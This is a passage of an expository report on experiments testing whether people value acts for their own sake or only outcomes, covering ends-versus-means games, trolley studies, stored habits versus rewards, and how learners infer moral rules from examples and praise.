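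An experiment could help to separate these explanations by having a computer sometimes cancel a greedy proposal before the responder sees it, and later telling her what happened. If she wanted the greedy proposer to end up with nothing, she should be as satisfied as if she had refused him herself, but if she values the act of refusing, she should feel that she missed her chance.

Some responders also refused when they had nobody to blame. In the game without a real choice, 18 per cent turned down the offer, and Blount's responders wanted more than a dollar even when a random device set the offer. They may have disliked inequality itself, like the students who paid to correct unequal incomes assigned by a computer. That motive seems weaker than the response to human greed.

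### Accepting an inequality one has chosen

To study how people value their own acts, experimenters need to vary a person's part in the outcome. *Agency and the Construction of Social Preference* (Shoham Choshen-Hillel and Ilan Yaniv, 2011) compared people who could choose how money was divided with people who could only say how satisfied they would be with the division. Those without a choice disliked receiving less than someone else. Those who could choose were more willing to give the other person extra money, even if they ended up with less than that person.

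Fehr and Schmidt's function can't explain this difference. For example, if a person and someone else each get five dollars, the outcome is worth 5 to her. If she gets five and the other person gets eight, it is worth 5 − 3α. If she dislikes being behind at all, she should prefer the equal division whether she chooses it or receives it.

An action-based reward can explain why she might choose the unequal division. If she values being generous, she gets that reward only when her choice gives the other person the extra three dollars. Here she values the act of helping someone at no cost to herself, not the act of dividing equally, so valuing acts can lead people towards or away from equality.

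But choosing and rating are different tasks. A person may compare herself with the other person when she rates how satisfied she would be, but look for the option that is easiest to defend when she has to choose. Being behind may also hurt less if she allowed it to happen, because it doesn't suggest that somebody thinks less of her. In that case her choice would only have removed something unpleasant from the outcome, and she needn't value generosity at all.

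### What the options are called

In the trade-off game of *Do the Right Thing* (2018), Valerio Capraro and David Rand changed the labels on the options but kept the payoffs the same. Participants chose between a division that gave everyone the same amount and an unequal one with a larger total. The labels presented the equal division as the moral choice to some participants and the division with the larger total as the moral choice to others. The labels shifted people's choices.

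Participants also played a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma, and those who had picked the option labelled as moral were more generous or cooperative, whether that option was the equal one or the one with the larger total. If generosity came from a concern for equality, people who chose the equal option should have been more generous under both sets of labels. Capraro and Rand conclude that people have a general preference for doing what they think is right, which this report calls an abstract-rule reward.

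This experiment separates concrete rewards from abstract ones, but not acts from outcomes. A label applies to an option, which includes both what the participant does and the division that results. Participants will therefore follow the label whether they want the right division or want to act rightly. Having a computer sometimes overrule the choice could distinguish these two motives here too.

Labels may also tell participants what the researcher approves of. People who try to please researchers would follow the label and then give generously in the next game. The rule-following tasks have the same problem. Or participants may have been unsure whether equality or the total mattered more, and treated the label as a hint about what others think. The second possibility is compatible with Capraro and Rand's conclusion, because someone who values following a norm has to find out what it requires.

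### Good results by bad means

In most of these experiments, participants also had their own money at stake. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, removed this motive from five of their six games. They recruited people from the participant pool of a laboratory in Bonn, mostly students, and analysed the choices of 548 of them. In a simple baseline choice between €15 for a charity treating children with cancer and €2 for another participant, 93 per cent chose the charity. (The analysis excludes the others.) The games then attached something objectionable to the better result:

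| Game | What a participant had to do for the better result | Share who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Give €2 to another participant, who would then donate €20, instead of donating €15 herself | 20% |
| Trolley | Redirect a donation, saving three lives in one Indian state instead of one in another | 22% |
| Group donation | Give up a vote for a donation that others had already cancelled, so that an outsider got €2 | 32% |
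| Rule-following | Walk a figure past red lights, which saved her own money | 37% |
| Lying | Tell another participant a lie that cost him €2 and earned the charity €15 | 39% |
| Statement | Declare anonymously that she supported the destruction of the environment, which earned the charity €15 | 44% |

The trolley game is based on a thought experiment in which a trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Bénabou and colleagues worked with Operation ASHA, a charity that treats tuberculosis in India, and estimated that €380 pays to treat five patients, one of whom would otherwise have died. Participants saw a skull moving towards three figures and could pull a slider to send it towards one. Pulling the slider moved the €380 to another Indian state and tripled it, which was enough to treat fifteen patients and save three lives on average.

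In Bénabou and colleagues' experiment, some participants knew that their decision had a 10 per cent chance of being carried out, and others knew that theirs was hypothetical. In the first group 24 per cent left the slider alone, compared with 21 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and Schonger's reasoning suggests that a person with mixed motives should be more likely to stick to her duty when nothing is at stake. The experiment showed no sign of this, although it could reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more.

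The bribe game is especially hard for an outcome theory to explain. The other participant received €2 whether or not the sender bribed him, because he took €2 for himself if she donated first. Refusing to bribe him therefore left him no better off and cost the charity €5. A preference for more money for the charity or for either participant can't explain why a fifth of participants refused.

In the group donation game, 32 per cent voted for a donation that they knew others had already cancelled. Their vote did no good and denied another person €2. Crumpler and Grossman's donors also performed a generous act that didn't help the charity, but they paid for it themselves. In the group donation game someone else paid, so the participants can hardly have been sacrificing their own interests to feel generous.

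Confusion could still explain some of these choices. To check, Bénabou and colleagues gave 122 other people versions in which the better result no longer required bad means, such as one where telling the truth earned the larger donation. Between 88 and 96 per cent chose the option that both principles favoured, far more than expected by chance.

This check doesn't catch everyone who ignored the consequences. Someone who picks the honest message without reading what it leads to will pick it in both versions of the lying game. In the trolley and rule-following games, a participant who does nothing counts as dutiful in the original and as correct in the check. Memory and comprehension questions are more useful here. About 80 per cent of participants later remembered the consequences in the statement and group donation games. Among those who passed such memory questions or answered the comprehension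 questions correctly at the first attempt, 17 to 38 per cent chose duty, depending on the game, a little lower than in the full sample.

The payment method may also have raised the figures. Apart from the trolley game, Bénabou and colleagues carried out only one of the decisions from each session. Chen and Schonger warn that this method can exaggerate generosity, because people act more dutifully when their choice probably won't be carried out. It could exaggerate refusals to lie or bribe for the same reason.

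### Does one kind of duty predict another?

If people differed mainly in how much weight they give to acts, those who refused to lie should also have tended to refuse the bribe and the statement. Bénabou and colleagues found almost no such pattern. The largest correlation between any two of the six games was 0.19, between the bribe and the statement, and several were slightly negative. Behaviour in the trolley game correlated only with lying, at 0.16.

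Slightly more than 10 per cent of participants never chose the dutiful option, about 27 per cent chose it once, half chose it two or three times and about 10 per cent chose it at least four times. If people's choices in different games had been unrelated, we would expect about 9, 28, 55 and 9 per cent, given the share who chose duty in each game. These figures are very close to what happened.

Selfishness was much more consistent. Participants who gave more in a dictator game also tended to trust, return favours and cooperate more, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.40. But generosity was nearly unrelated to choices between ends and means. Those who left the trolley's slider alone gave an average of €6.50 out of €20 to a charity, and those who pulled it gave only 13 cents more.

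Bénabou and colleagues conclude that people have no stable consequentialist or duty-based type and that the situation determines which principle they follow. David Hugh-Jones and Valerio Capraro reviewed this work for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Both found it interesting but thought it did not show that duty-based preferences are unstable in general.

David Reinstein, who summarised the evaluations, agreed with Hugh-Jones that the choices in the games may not trigger the norms they are supposed to test. Reinstein thought that paying a participant €2 to make him donate was nothing like bribing an official, and that the lie felt more like bluffing in poker. If participants saw no bribe or lie, choosing the better result doesn't show that they would bribe or lie for a good cause. The objection is less damaging to the finding that many people refused, because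 they presumably had some reason to give up the better result, even if it wasn't a norm against bribery.

Capraro (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"*, also objected that the life-saving game may misrepresent Kant's categorical imperative. One possible reason is that redirecting a donation withdraws help from a patient, whereas Kant opposed using people merely as means. Someone who rejects using people this way may still accept redirecting a donation.

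Capraro's other objection, which matters more here, is that there are many duty-based rules, and a person can have a stable attitude to each without having the same attitude to all. Someone may have learned a strict norm against lying but no norm about anonymous statements. Bénabou and colleagues' data support him. Participants answered the classical version of the trolley problem a week before or after the life-saving version, and their answers to the two had a correlation of 0.50. People were fairly consistent across these two versions of the same dilemma, but not across different dilemmas.

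This is what we would expect if norms attach rewards to particular acts. It fits less well with a single general reward for following norms, like the one in Krupka and Weber's function. A person with a strong reward of that kind should follow the traffic-light rule and also refuse to lie, but the correlation between these two choices was zero. Rule-following was also only weakly correlated (0.11) with generosity in the dictator game. A general reward might still be consistent with these results if participants disagreed about which norms applied, since a norm of helping sick children might require the lie. Testing this would require asking each participant what she thought the norm required in each game.

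In November 2024, Bénabou and colleagues registered a plan for an additional experiment on whether people prefer to randomise in these dilemmas. A wish to randomise could indicate that people feel torn between the two principles, which a single choice would not show. When The Unjournal published its summary, Henkel reported that the team was preparing a new version of the paper and would use the evaluations to improve it.

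### Which theories the results exclude

Taken together, these experiments make it very unlikely that everyone's rewards depend only on who ends up with what. A theorist who thinks that only payoffs matter could explain each experiment separately. The Zurich participants might have chosen carelessly, the responders might have wanted revenge, and the people who followed labels might have been trying to please the researchers. But these explanations have little in common, and none of them explains why a fifth of participants refused a bribe that would have left nobody worse off.

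The results also don't fit the idea that everyone puts duty first. If everyone did, gifts would not have changed with the probability, and most participants would have refused to obtain good results by bad means. But a majority chose the better result in every one of Bénabou and colleagues' games. Mixed motives are more plausible, but the mixture can't be a single fixed weight that each person applies to all acts in all situations.

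An outcome view is consistent with most of these results if the state includes intentions, beliefs and self-image. But it needs different features for different experiments. The proposer's intentions explain the refusals in Falk's games but not the gifts in shredded envelopes. To explain those gifts, a theorist would need to include the giver's memory of her own choice in the state.

None of the experiments shows that the value of an act belongs to the reward function. Suppose a participant in Zurich has a stored value for generous acts, learned from years of praise, and weighs it against a calculation of what her gift will cost today. When her envelope is likely to be shredded, the expected cost falls but the stored value stays the same, so she gives more. She would also give more if she valued giving for its own sake, but she may only have a habit of giving.

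## Whether aversion to harmful actions is a reward or a habit

Just as a habit of giving and a reward for giving can lead to the same gift, a habit and a reward can lead people to avoid the same act. A woman may recoil from pushing a stranger because her reward function, R, penalises pushing. Or she may recoil because pushing people has led to tears, anger and punishment in the past, and her stored action value, Q, still reflects those results. In the second case, she has no objection to pushing in itself. Psychologists have called both kinds of aversion action-based, so evidence for a habit can easily be mistaken for evidence that people value acts for their own sake.

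Cushman's dual-system theory of morality distinguishes an "outcome-based" mental system, which calculates values, from an "action-based" one, which relies on stored values. But he acknowledges that the reward for either system could depend on an outcome, such as having food in one's belly, or on an action, such as shovelling food into one's mouth. His distinction concerns how people decide, whereas the outcome view and the action view differ on what people find rewarding.

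Cushman uses the theory to explain why people judge two versions of the trolley problem differently. Most people approve of flipping a switch that diverts the trolley from five people towards one. Only a small minority approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, although this also kills one person to save five. If people only counted lives, they would approve of both. But pushing people has usually ended badly, on the playground and in films, so the act has a negative stored value, while flipping a switch has no such history. Stored values also depend on the situation, so swinging a hammer has a negative value when it is aimed at a shin and a positive one when it is aimed at a nail.

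The standard demonstration of a stored value comes from rats. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever for food. Rats with a brain lesion that stopped the planning system from guiding their behaviour kept pressing the lever after they had eaten their fill. Ayars writes that actions with a high stored value "become intrinsically rewarding". In a Markov decision process, however, the stored value Q of pressing the lever has risen, while the reward function R has stayed the same. If the lever stopped producing food for good, we would expect the rats to stop pressing it eventually.

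### What happens when the consequences change

Suppose an actress has to shove a colleague onto a soft mat at every rehearsal. Shoving people has always cost her 10 in the past, but now nobody gets hurt, and the director's approval is worth 2 to her. If she has a habit of avoiding shoving, with a stored value of −10 and a learning rate of 0.2, the first rehearsal changes this value to:

−10 + 0.2 × (2 − (−10)) = −7.6

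The second rehearsal raises the action's habitual value to −5.68. The value is still just below zero after eight rehearsals and reaches 0.39 after nine, even though she knew from the start that the mat was soft.

If her reward function instead penalises the act of shoving by 10, each rehearsal gives her a reward of 2 − 10 = −8, no matter how many she has done. The table shows the value of shoving for four actresses, who differ in what they dislike and in how they decide.

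| What she dislikes | How she decides | Before the first rehearsal | After five | After ten | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual results of shoving | Works out the consequences | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The usual results of shoving | Uses a stored value | −10 | −1.93 | 0.71 | 2 |
| The act of shoving | Works out the consequences | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| The act of shoving | Uses a stored value | −10 | −8.66 | −8.21 | −8 |

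At the first rehearsal, every actress except the first feels aversion. An experimenter who sees the others hesitate can conclude that they aren't only weighing the consequences, but can't tell whether they dislike the act or avoid it out of habit. The experimenter can distinguish the second actress from the last two only after repeated experience. The fourth both dislikes the act and decides by habit, so evidence that someone acts from habit doesn't rule out a reward for the act.

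This test works only if the actresses have to keep shoving. If they could refuse, at a value of 0, the second actress would refuse as long as her stored value for shoving was negative, and would never learn that shoving had become harmless. Fading is also less conclusive than persistence, because people who learned to dislike an act may be able to unlearn the dislike, so either Q or R may have changed.

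### Long experience of anonymous games

Morris and Cushman apply similar reasoning to norm compliance. Someone who shares out of habit should gradually stop sharing if she plays many anonymous games in which sharing earns her nothing. If people keep sharing after long experience of such games, this suggests that the norm has changed the reward function, R.

But a habit of sharing can also persist because the person never tries the greedy option. The person who carried stored values of 5 for equal offers and 4.5 for greedy ones into the dictator game gets the five dollars she expects from each equal split. Her stored values therefore don't change, and she could keep splitting equally indefinitely. If she kept nine dollars once, the stored value of the greedy option would rise to 4.5 + 0.2 × (9 − 4.5) = 5.4, and she would switch. Persistence is therefore better evidence of a changed R in people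 who have tried both options, or at least seen what the other one pays.

An hour in a laboratory may also be too short for a habit to fade. With a learning rate of 0.01, which might suit a habit of many years, the old value would keep 82 per cent of its weight after twenty rounds. Participants who repeated Gächter and colleagues' traffic-light task waited more often as they went on, which is some evidence against a quickly fading habit, but they did the task only three times.

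Contributions in repeated public goods games usually fall from round to round, as they would if cooperation were a fading habit. But when Andreoni unexpectedly restarted such a game in a 1988 experiment, contributions rose again, especially among people who had stayed in the same group. Announcing a restart should not bring back a habit that people had lost through experience. Contributions could instead fall because people want to cooperate only with cooperators and stop expecting others to cooperate.

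### Cooperation under time pressure

Looking up a stored value takes less time than working out consequences, so if people cooperate out of habit, they should cooperate more when they have to decide quickly. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported this result in 2012. In one of their experiments, people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more to a public good than people who had to wait at least ten seconds. Their explanation is that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, and they bring the habit into the laboratory.

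In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories. When they followed the original study and analysed only the participants who had kept to the time limits, those under time pressure contributed about 10 percentage points more. But about two-thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline, and when they included everyone, the difference disappeared (−0.4 points). Leaving out slow participants can create a difference even if time pressure has no effect, because people who answer quickly may be more cooperative to begin with, or may not have understood the game.

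Later studies have not fully settled the matter. In *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), Ozan Isler, John Maule and Chris Starmer got more people to meet the deadline and found more cooperation under time pressure. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments that had tried in various ways to make people rely on intuition. They found a small overall increase in cooperation, but no clear effect when they excluded six experiments that had told participants to follow their emotions.

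The evidence from time pressure that cooperation is habitual is therefore weak, but this weakness doesn't support the view that the reward function has changed. A person who values cooperating for its own sake may recognise that she does as quickly as she could retrieve a habitual response. A habit may also survive slow deliberation if she sees no reason to override it.

### Bodily responses to pretend harm

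There is better evidence that harmful acts feel bad in themselves. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked people to perform violent acts that they knew were harmless. Participants hit an experimenter's fake shin, a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg, with a hammer. They also smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a disabled metal handgun in the experimenter's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third performed similar movements without the violence, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

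Before each act, participants spent a minute thinking about what they were going to do or see. The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels narrow and had been linked to negative stress in earlier research. During these minutes, it rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform pretend harm, 34 in people about to watch it and 29 in people about to perform the harmless acts. Even in the minute before the first act, the average increases were about 90, 31 and 30 respectively.

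None of the participants expected anyone to get hurt, so they weren't responding to a predicted harm. They may have imagined an injury anyway, but Cushman and colleagues argue that people who were about to watch should have imagined it just as vividly. The difference between performing and watching therefore suggests that the act itself was aversive.

There are three reasons for caution. Participants reported similar levels of negative feeling whether they performed or watched the actions, so only the bodily measure showed the difference. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 108 participants from the physiological analysis, mostly because of faulty equipment, experimenter error or implausible readings. And someone about to swing a hammer at another person may worry about missing the pipe or looking cruel, while a spectator has less to worry about.

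The experiment can't show whether the aversion was a reward or a habit, because it resembles the first rehearsal in the table, where both accounts predict a negative value. Cushman and colleagues favour learning by association. They cite the psychologist James Blair, who proposed that children find other people's distress unpleasant and come to dislike the acts that regularly cause it. Distress would then be the original punishment, and the aversion to hitting would be a negative value learned from it and stored.

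The response did not change significantly between earlier and later acts, but this is weak evidence about whether it would fade, since participants performed five different acts once each. In a better test, participants would fire the same disabled gun dozens of times. The test would also need to compare the gun with something harmless but startling, such as a loud noise, because people get used to most things they experience repeatedly. If the response to the gun faded no faster than the response to the noise, and returned in full the next day, a stored value would be a less convincing explanation.

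### Aversion and moral judgement

An aversion to performing an act could also influence how people judge others who perform it. *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) tested this by measuring two kinds of aversion. Participants reported how much it would upset them to perform a violent but harmless act, such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a retractable stage knife. They also reported how much it would upset them to witness suffering they hadn't caused, such as someone stepping on broken glass. The same participants judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several.

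In the first experiment, with 330 participants, both aversions predicted how wrong people thought the harm was about equally well (correlations of 0.35 and 0.34). The questions about aversion came just before the dilemmas and may have influenced the answers, so for the second experiment Miller and colleagues contacted people who had judged such dilemmas two to three years earlier. Among the 93 with usable answers, aversion to acts still predicted the old judgements, with a correlation of 0.31. Aversion to outcomes predicted almost nothing after accounting for aversion to acts. In the third experiment, separate groups answered the two sets of questions, and the correlations were 0.49 for acts and 0.15 for outcomes.

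Ayars summarises this work as showing that aversion to acts predicted moral judgement and aversion to outcomes did not. This is true of the second and third experiments but not the first. Miller and colleagues point out that the dilemmas may also hide the effect of aversion to outcomes, because people die whichever option one chooses. Someone who hates suffering therefore has reason both to condemn the killing and to approve of it.

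The fifth experiment avoided this problem by including only one victim. Participants read about a terminally ill man who wanted to die and 23 ways another man might kill him at his request, such as giving him pills, suffocating him with a pillow or shooting him. One group rated how wrong each method was, and another rated how much suffering it would cause. A third group imagined acting out each killing in a film, with no possibility of harm, and rated how much this would upset them.

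The average wrongness rating of a method of killing correlated at 0.68 with the suffering it was expected to cause and at 0.66 with how upsetting it was to act out. Those two ratings were almost unrelated, and together they explained 79 per cent of the variation in wrongness between methods. They would explain much less of the variation between individual people, because averaging removes most of the disagreement. People's judgements therefore seem to reflect the outcome and the act about equally, at least when they compare ways of killing.

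Even this result doesn't show whether the aversion belongs to R or Q. Participants may have found a pretend shooting upsetting because they dislike the act of shooting someone, or because every shooting they had seen or heard of ended badly. Both explanations also have to account for harm done without a violent movement. In the fourth experiment, aversion to acts like the stage-knife stabbing predicted judgements of dilemmas in which nobody used direct force on the victim (0.31), though perhaps less well than judgements of violent ones (0.38). Miller and colleagues suggest that people can acquire an aversion to particular movements and also to an abstract kind of act, such as "doing harm". They distinguish this from an aversion to harm itself, since someone who dislikes doing harm may not be equally troubled by harm that others do.

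### Can habits produce moral rules?

Ayars accepts that people may learn aversions in the way Cushman describes, but doubts that these aversions can explain moral judgement, because people avoid many acts that they don't consider wrong. Someone who has burned herself on a stove may flinch at the thought of touching one, but she doesn't condemn other people for touching one. A defender of the theory can reply that the stored value is only one part of a moral judgement, and that another part, such as a rule, determines which aversions count as moral. This seems right, but it means that a stored aversion alone is not an internalised norm.

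A second objection is that the theory's main predictions lacked evidence. If aversions come from past rewards and punishments, people with different histories should make different moral judgements, other things being equal. People should also condemn typical ways of causing harm more than unusual ones. Miller and colleagues describe a then-unpublished experiment by Kyle Dillon and Cushman that partly supports the second prediction. Participants' blood pressure rose more when they considered pulling the trigger of a pretend gun by hand than with a string. However, the experiment measured aversion rather than moral judgement, and didn't measure participants' histories.

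In a later study, *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flugge and colleagues, 2020), people learned which choices would prevent painful electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. They relied more on stored values when the shocks would go to the stranger than when they would receive the shocks themselves. People can therefore learn to avoid harming others by habit, though an arbitrary choice in a laboratory is very different from a lifelong aversion to pushing people.

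It is also unclear how people would learn the stored values that Cushman's theory relies on. Most people have never shot anyone, so they would have to learn by watching others or hearing what happened to them. Ayars calls the evidence for such learning tentative, because the brain signals associated with it are weaker when people observe a reward than when they receive one, and some studies didn't find these signals at all.

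Her third objection concerns intentions. People usually judge it worse to harm someone as a means, as on the footbridge, than as a side effect, as with the switch. Cushman explains this by treating the choice of a subgoal as an action with its own stored value. Choosing the subgoal "harm a person" has usually led to distress and punishment, while choosing "divert a train" has not. Ayars replies that this explanation rests on unsupported assumptions. For instance, a child who knocks someone over while chasing a ball sees much the same distress as one who does it to get the ball. If children learn to treat the two cases differently, it may be because adults punish the second more severely, but then the adults must already have a rule about intentions. Ayars mentions that people may instead have such a rule in mind, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect but not as a means.

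The more abstract the action, the less its value resembles a simple habit. Putting a powder in a drink has no history of bad outcomes, so a person can avoid poisoning someone by habit only if she first recognises the act as poisoning, which requires her to predict what the powder will do. The stored value of poisoning would then reflect the victim's death but not the five people whom that death would save. A mind could work this way, but habits are supposed to work without such predictions.

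Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, asks instead how far we should trust moral intuitions learned in this way. Such intuitions are only as good as the experience behind them. Pushing people usually causes harm and rarely saves anyone, so an intuition against pushing may be sound in ordinary life but misleading on the footbridge, where the usual link between the act and its results no longer holds. This argument is compatible with habit being the source of moral rules. If anything, Greene assumes that it is, and questions how much authority the rules have as a result.

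The strength of his criticism depends on whether the aversion belongs to Q or to R. If a woman refuses to push the man because of a stored value, she is relying on a forecast that is wrong in this case, and on reflection she might want to correct it. If she dislikes killing in itself, she can know exactly what will happen to the five people and still refuse. She may be making a moral mistake, but better information about the consequences would not correct it.

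## What learners infer from examples, praise and punishment

People often learn norms by being told the rule, not only from the distress and punishment that follow their own acts. May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* quotes Nichols, a philosopher, as saying that "it would be a sadistic parent who opted to use reinforcement learning" instead of telling the child the rule.

But what adults tell children is usually incomplete. Suppose a girl's parents tell her off for leaving the garden gate open. She could conclude that she must not leave the gate open, or that the gate must not be open. If she draws the first conclusion, she will walk past a gate that her brother has left open, but if she draws the second, she will close it. The scolding fits both conclusions, so what she comes to value depends partly on how she interprets it.

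### Why examples of acts suggest a rule about acts

In *Rational rules*, Nichols calls a rule act-based if it forbids producing certain consequences but doesn't forbid letting them occur or persist. A consequence-based rule forbids both. Producing the consequences breaks both kinds of rule, so no number of examples of people doing so can refute the consequence-based rule.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that such examples still favour the narrower rule because of the size principle. Under this principle, when several hypotheses fit the evidence, the one that allows the fewest possibilities is the most probable, other things being equal. May illustrates it with a friend who picks one of several dice, with six to ten sides, and rolls it twelve times without getting more than a five. Any of the dice could produce this run, but a six-sided die does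 so about 11 per cent of the time, (5/6)¹², and a ten-sided die only 0.02 per cent of the time, (1/2)¹². The run is about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die.

The same calculation works for rules. Suppose a boy is learning a nursery rule about toys on the floor. He can think of ten ways of dropping a toy there and ten ways of leaving a toy that someone else has dropped. If the rule is act-based, only the ten ways of dropping a toy break it, and each has a 1/10 chance of being the example he sees. If the rule is consequence-based, all twenty break it, and each has a 1/20 chance. After n examples of dropping, the evidence favours the act-based rule by:

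(1/10)ⁿ / (1/20)ⁿ = 2ⁿ

If he initially considered the two rules equally likely, the probability of the act-based rule is 67 per cent after one example, 89 per cent after three and 97 per cent after five. It falls to zero if he sees a child get into trouble for leaving someone else's toy on the floor, because the act-based rule doesn't forbid that.

This assumes that the examples are a random sample of everything the rule forbids, but adults may notice what children do more readily than what they leave undone. Suppose 90 per cent of scoldings under a consequence-based rule concern dropping. Each example of dropping then multiplies the odds of the act-based rule by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and after five examples its probability is 63 per cent. A child who didn't allow for this would be too confident that the rule was act-based.

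May notes that one's own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises. If adults only ever scold a child for breaking her own promises, the size principle favours a rule against breaking her own promises over a rule to minimise broken promises in general. She would grow up to share the common-sense view that Abe should keep his promise even if Bert and Carl then break theirs. Similarly, the harms that people intend are a subset of those they foresee, which gives another explanation of why people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Ayars doubted that stored aversions could explain this difference.

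### Experiments with unfamiliar rules

Nichols and colleagues tested this account by showing people examples of rule violations and then asking about new cases. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants who saw only examples of people causing an outcome extended the rule to other ways of causing it, but not to failures to prevent it. Participants applied the rule to such failures only if the examples included some.

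Participants inferred an act-based rule from just one example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle alone doesn't justify much confidence after one example (67 per cent in the nursery), so they probably expected rules to be act-based from the start. This expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn it. On their account, people meet mostly act-based rules, so they form an overhypothesis, a generalisation about what rules are usually like, and apply it to new rules.

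Ayars and Nichols tested this in three studies. In one, participants learned either three consequence-based rules or three act-based ones before they saw examples of a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In another, three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than one. In the last, participants who had read about laws that punished accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too than those who had read about laws that did not.

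These results show that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it, since people could also revise an innate one. It is also puzzling that the expectation changed so easily. Suppose someone has learned 200 rules, 180 of them act-based. A standard estimate of the probability that the next will be act-based is (180 + 1) / (200 + 2), or 90 per cent. Learning three consequence-based rules would reduce this only to 181/205, or 88 per cent, a change that an experiment could hardly detect. Participants may have formed a separate expectation about the rules in the experiment. If so, the studies show how people adapt to a new setting, and their general expectation could be much harder to change.

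Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people also use the size principle to infer if a rule covers everybody or only one group. They showed 480 adults an island where two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, lived together. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers from one group were each described as breaking a rule.

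If the rule applied to everyone and this group made up 20 per cent of the islanders, four random violators would all belong to it only 0.16 per cent of the time (0.2⁴). If the group made up 80 per cent, this would happen 41 per cent of the time. Participants should therefore have been less willing to extend the rule to the other group when the sampled group was small. As expected, they did so 28 per cent of the time when it was small and 48 per cent when it was large. But someone who initially considered a universal rule and a group-only rule equally likely, and followed the size principle exactly, would have put the probability of a universal rule at less than 1 per cent for the small group and 29 per cent for the large one. Partington and colleagues conclude that people lean towards inclusive rules.

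They also tested 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds responded to the size of the group, but five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone regardless of group size. This is a problem for the theory because children learn many norms before they are seven. The task may explain the younger children's results, since three- and four-year-olds have used similar statistical evidence to infer what another person likes. Still, evidence that adults can reason this way doesn't show that young children learn norms that way.

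### From a rule to a value

The distinction between doing and allowing is similar but not identical to the one between the action view and the outcome view. Even a consequence-based rule is about a person's own conduct. A boy who values complying with such a rule will pick up a toy that someone else has dropped, but he has no reason to mind toys on the floor of a nursery he can't enter. On the outcome view, he would mind those too. Participants in the experiments were asked whether somebody had broken a rule, so their answers couldn't distinguish valuing compliance from valuing the outcome.

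In terms of the abstract-rule reward, examples teach the learner only n(s), the action that the norm prescribes in each state, so they also don't explain why complying is worth anything to her.

People could move from a rule about acts to a value about outcomes by asking what the rule is for. *Learning social rules* argues that people who understand a rule's purpose can extend it to cases where it would serve that purpose, and improve it where it fails. The girl with the garden gate may realise that her parents want to keep the dog in. She will then close the gate after her brother, block a hole in the fence, and perhaps stop caring about the gate while the dog is at the vet. The post objects that people who only learned what others taught them to do and not do could never improve their rules.

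May makes a related point about adults, attributing Americans' rapid change of attitude towards gay people partly to people noticing an inconsistency between loving a gay relative and condemning other gay couples. This is not an inference from examples of violations. May also thinks that rules about failures to act are common, citing unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols's theory can accommodate these rules, because children may see people get into trouble for breaking them. But if they are common, it is less obvious that most of the rules people learn are act-based, as the overhypothesis requires.

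### Praise as a reward and praise as a signal

Psychologists have often assumed that praise and punishment work like other rewards. On this assumption, a child who gets a hug for using the toilet uses it again to get another hug. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that praise works better if the learner treats it as information about the value of an action.

They illustrate this with two imagined learners. Maria, a toddler, is struggling to open a box. Her mother encourages her and then leaves, and Maria keeps trying until it opens. Allen doesn't care for short, clear sentences at first, but his mentor praises him for writing them. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, yet he keeps writing that way because he has come to find it satisfying. If praise were only a reward, both habits should have faded when it stopped.

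Maria presumably wanted the box open all along. She learned from her mother's encouragement that trying would probably work, which is a fact about the transition function, T. By contrast, Allen's reward function, R, has changed. Treating praise as information fully explains why Maria persists but only part of what happened to Allen, because someone can believe that clear sentences are good without enjoying them.

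Ho and his co-workers later tested which use of praise people have in mind when they teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner adds up the praise and punishment it expects and picks the action with the highest total. An action-signalling learner tries to work out the target policy π*, which is what the teacher wants it to do in each state. It does so by asking how likely the teacher's feedback f would be under each possible policy:

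P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × ...

Suppose a dog called Fido thinks his owner is equally likely to want him to follow the garden path or to cross the flowerbeds, and that she gives the right feedback nine times out of ten. If she gives him a biscuit for a step along the path, the probability that she wants him on the path rises to 90 per cent. A biscuit for the next step raises it to almost 99 per cent.

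The two learners behave alike in simple tasks, such as pressing one lever once. They come apart when a teacher rewards the steps towards a goal. Suppose Fido is two steps from the house, and his owner gives him a biscuit, worth 1, for each step towards it. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, walking straight in is worth:

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

But he could also take one step forward, one step back, and repeat this for ever. He would then get a biscuit on every other step, which is worth:

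1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

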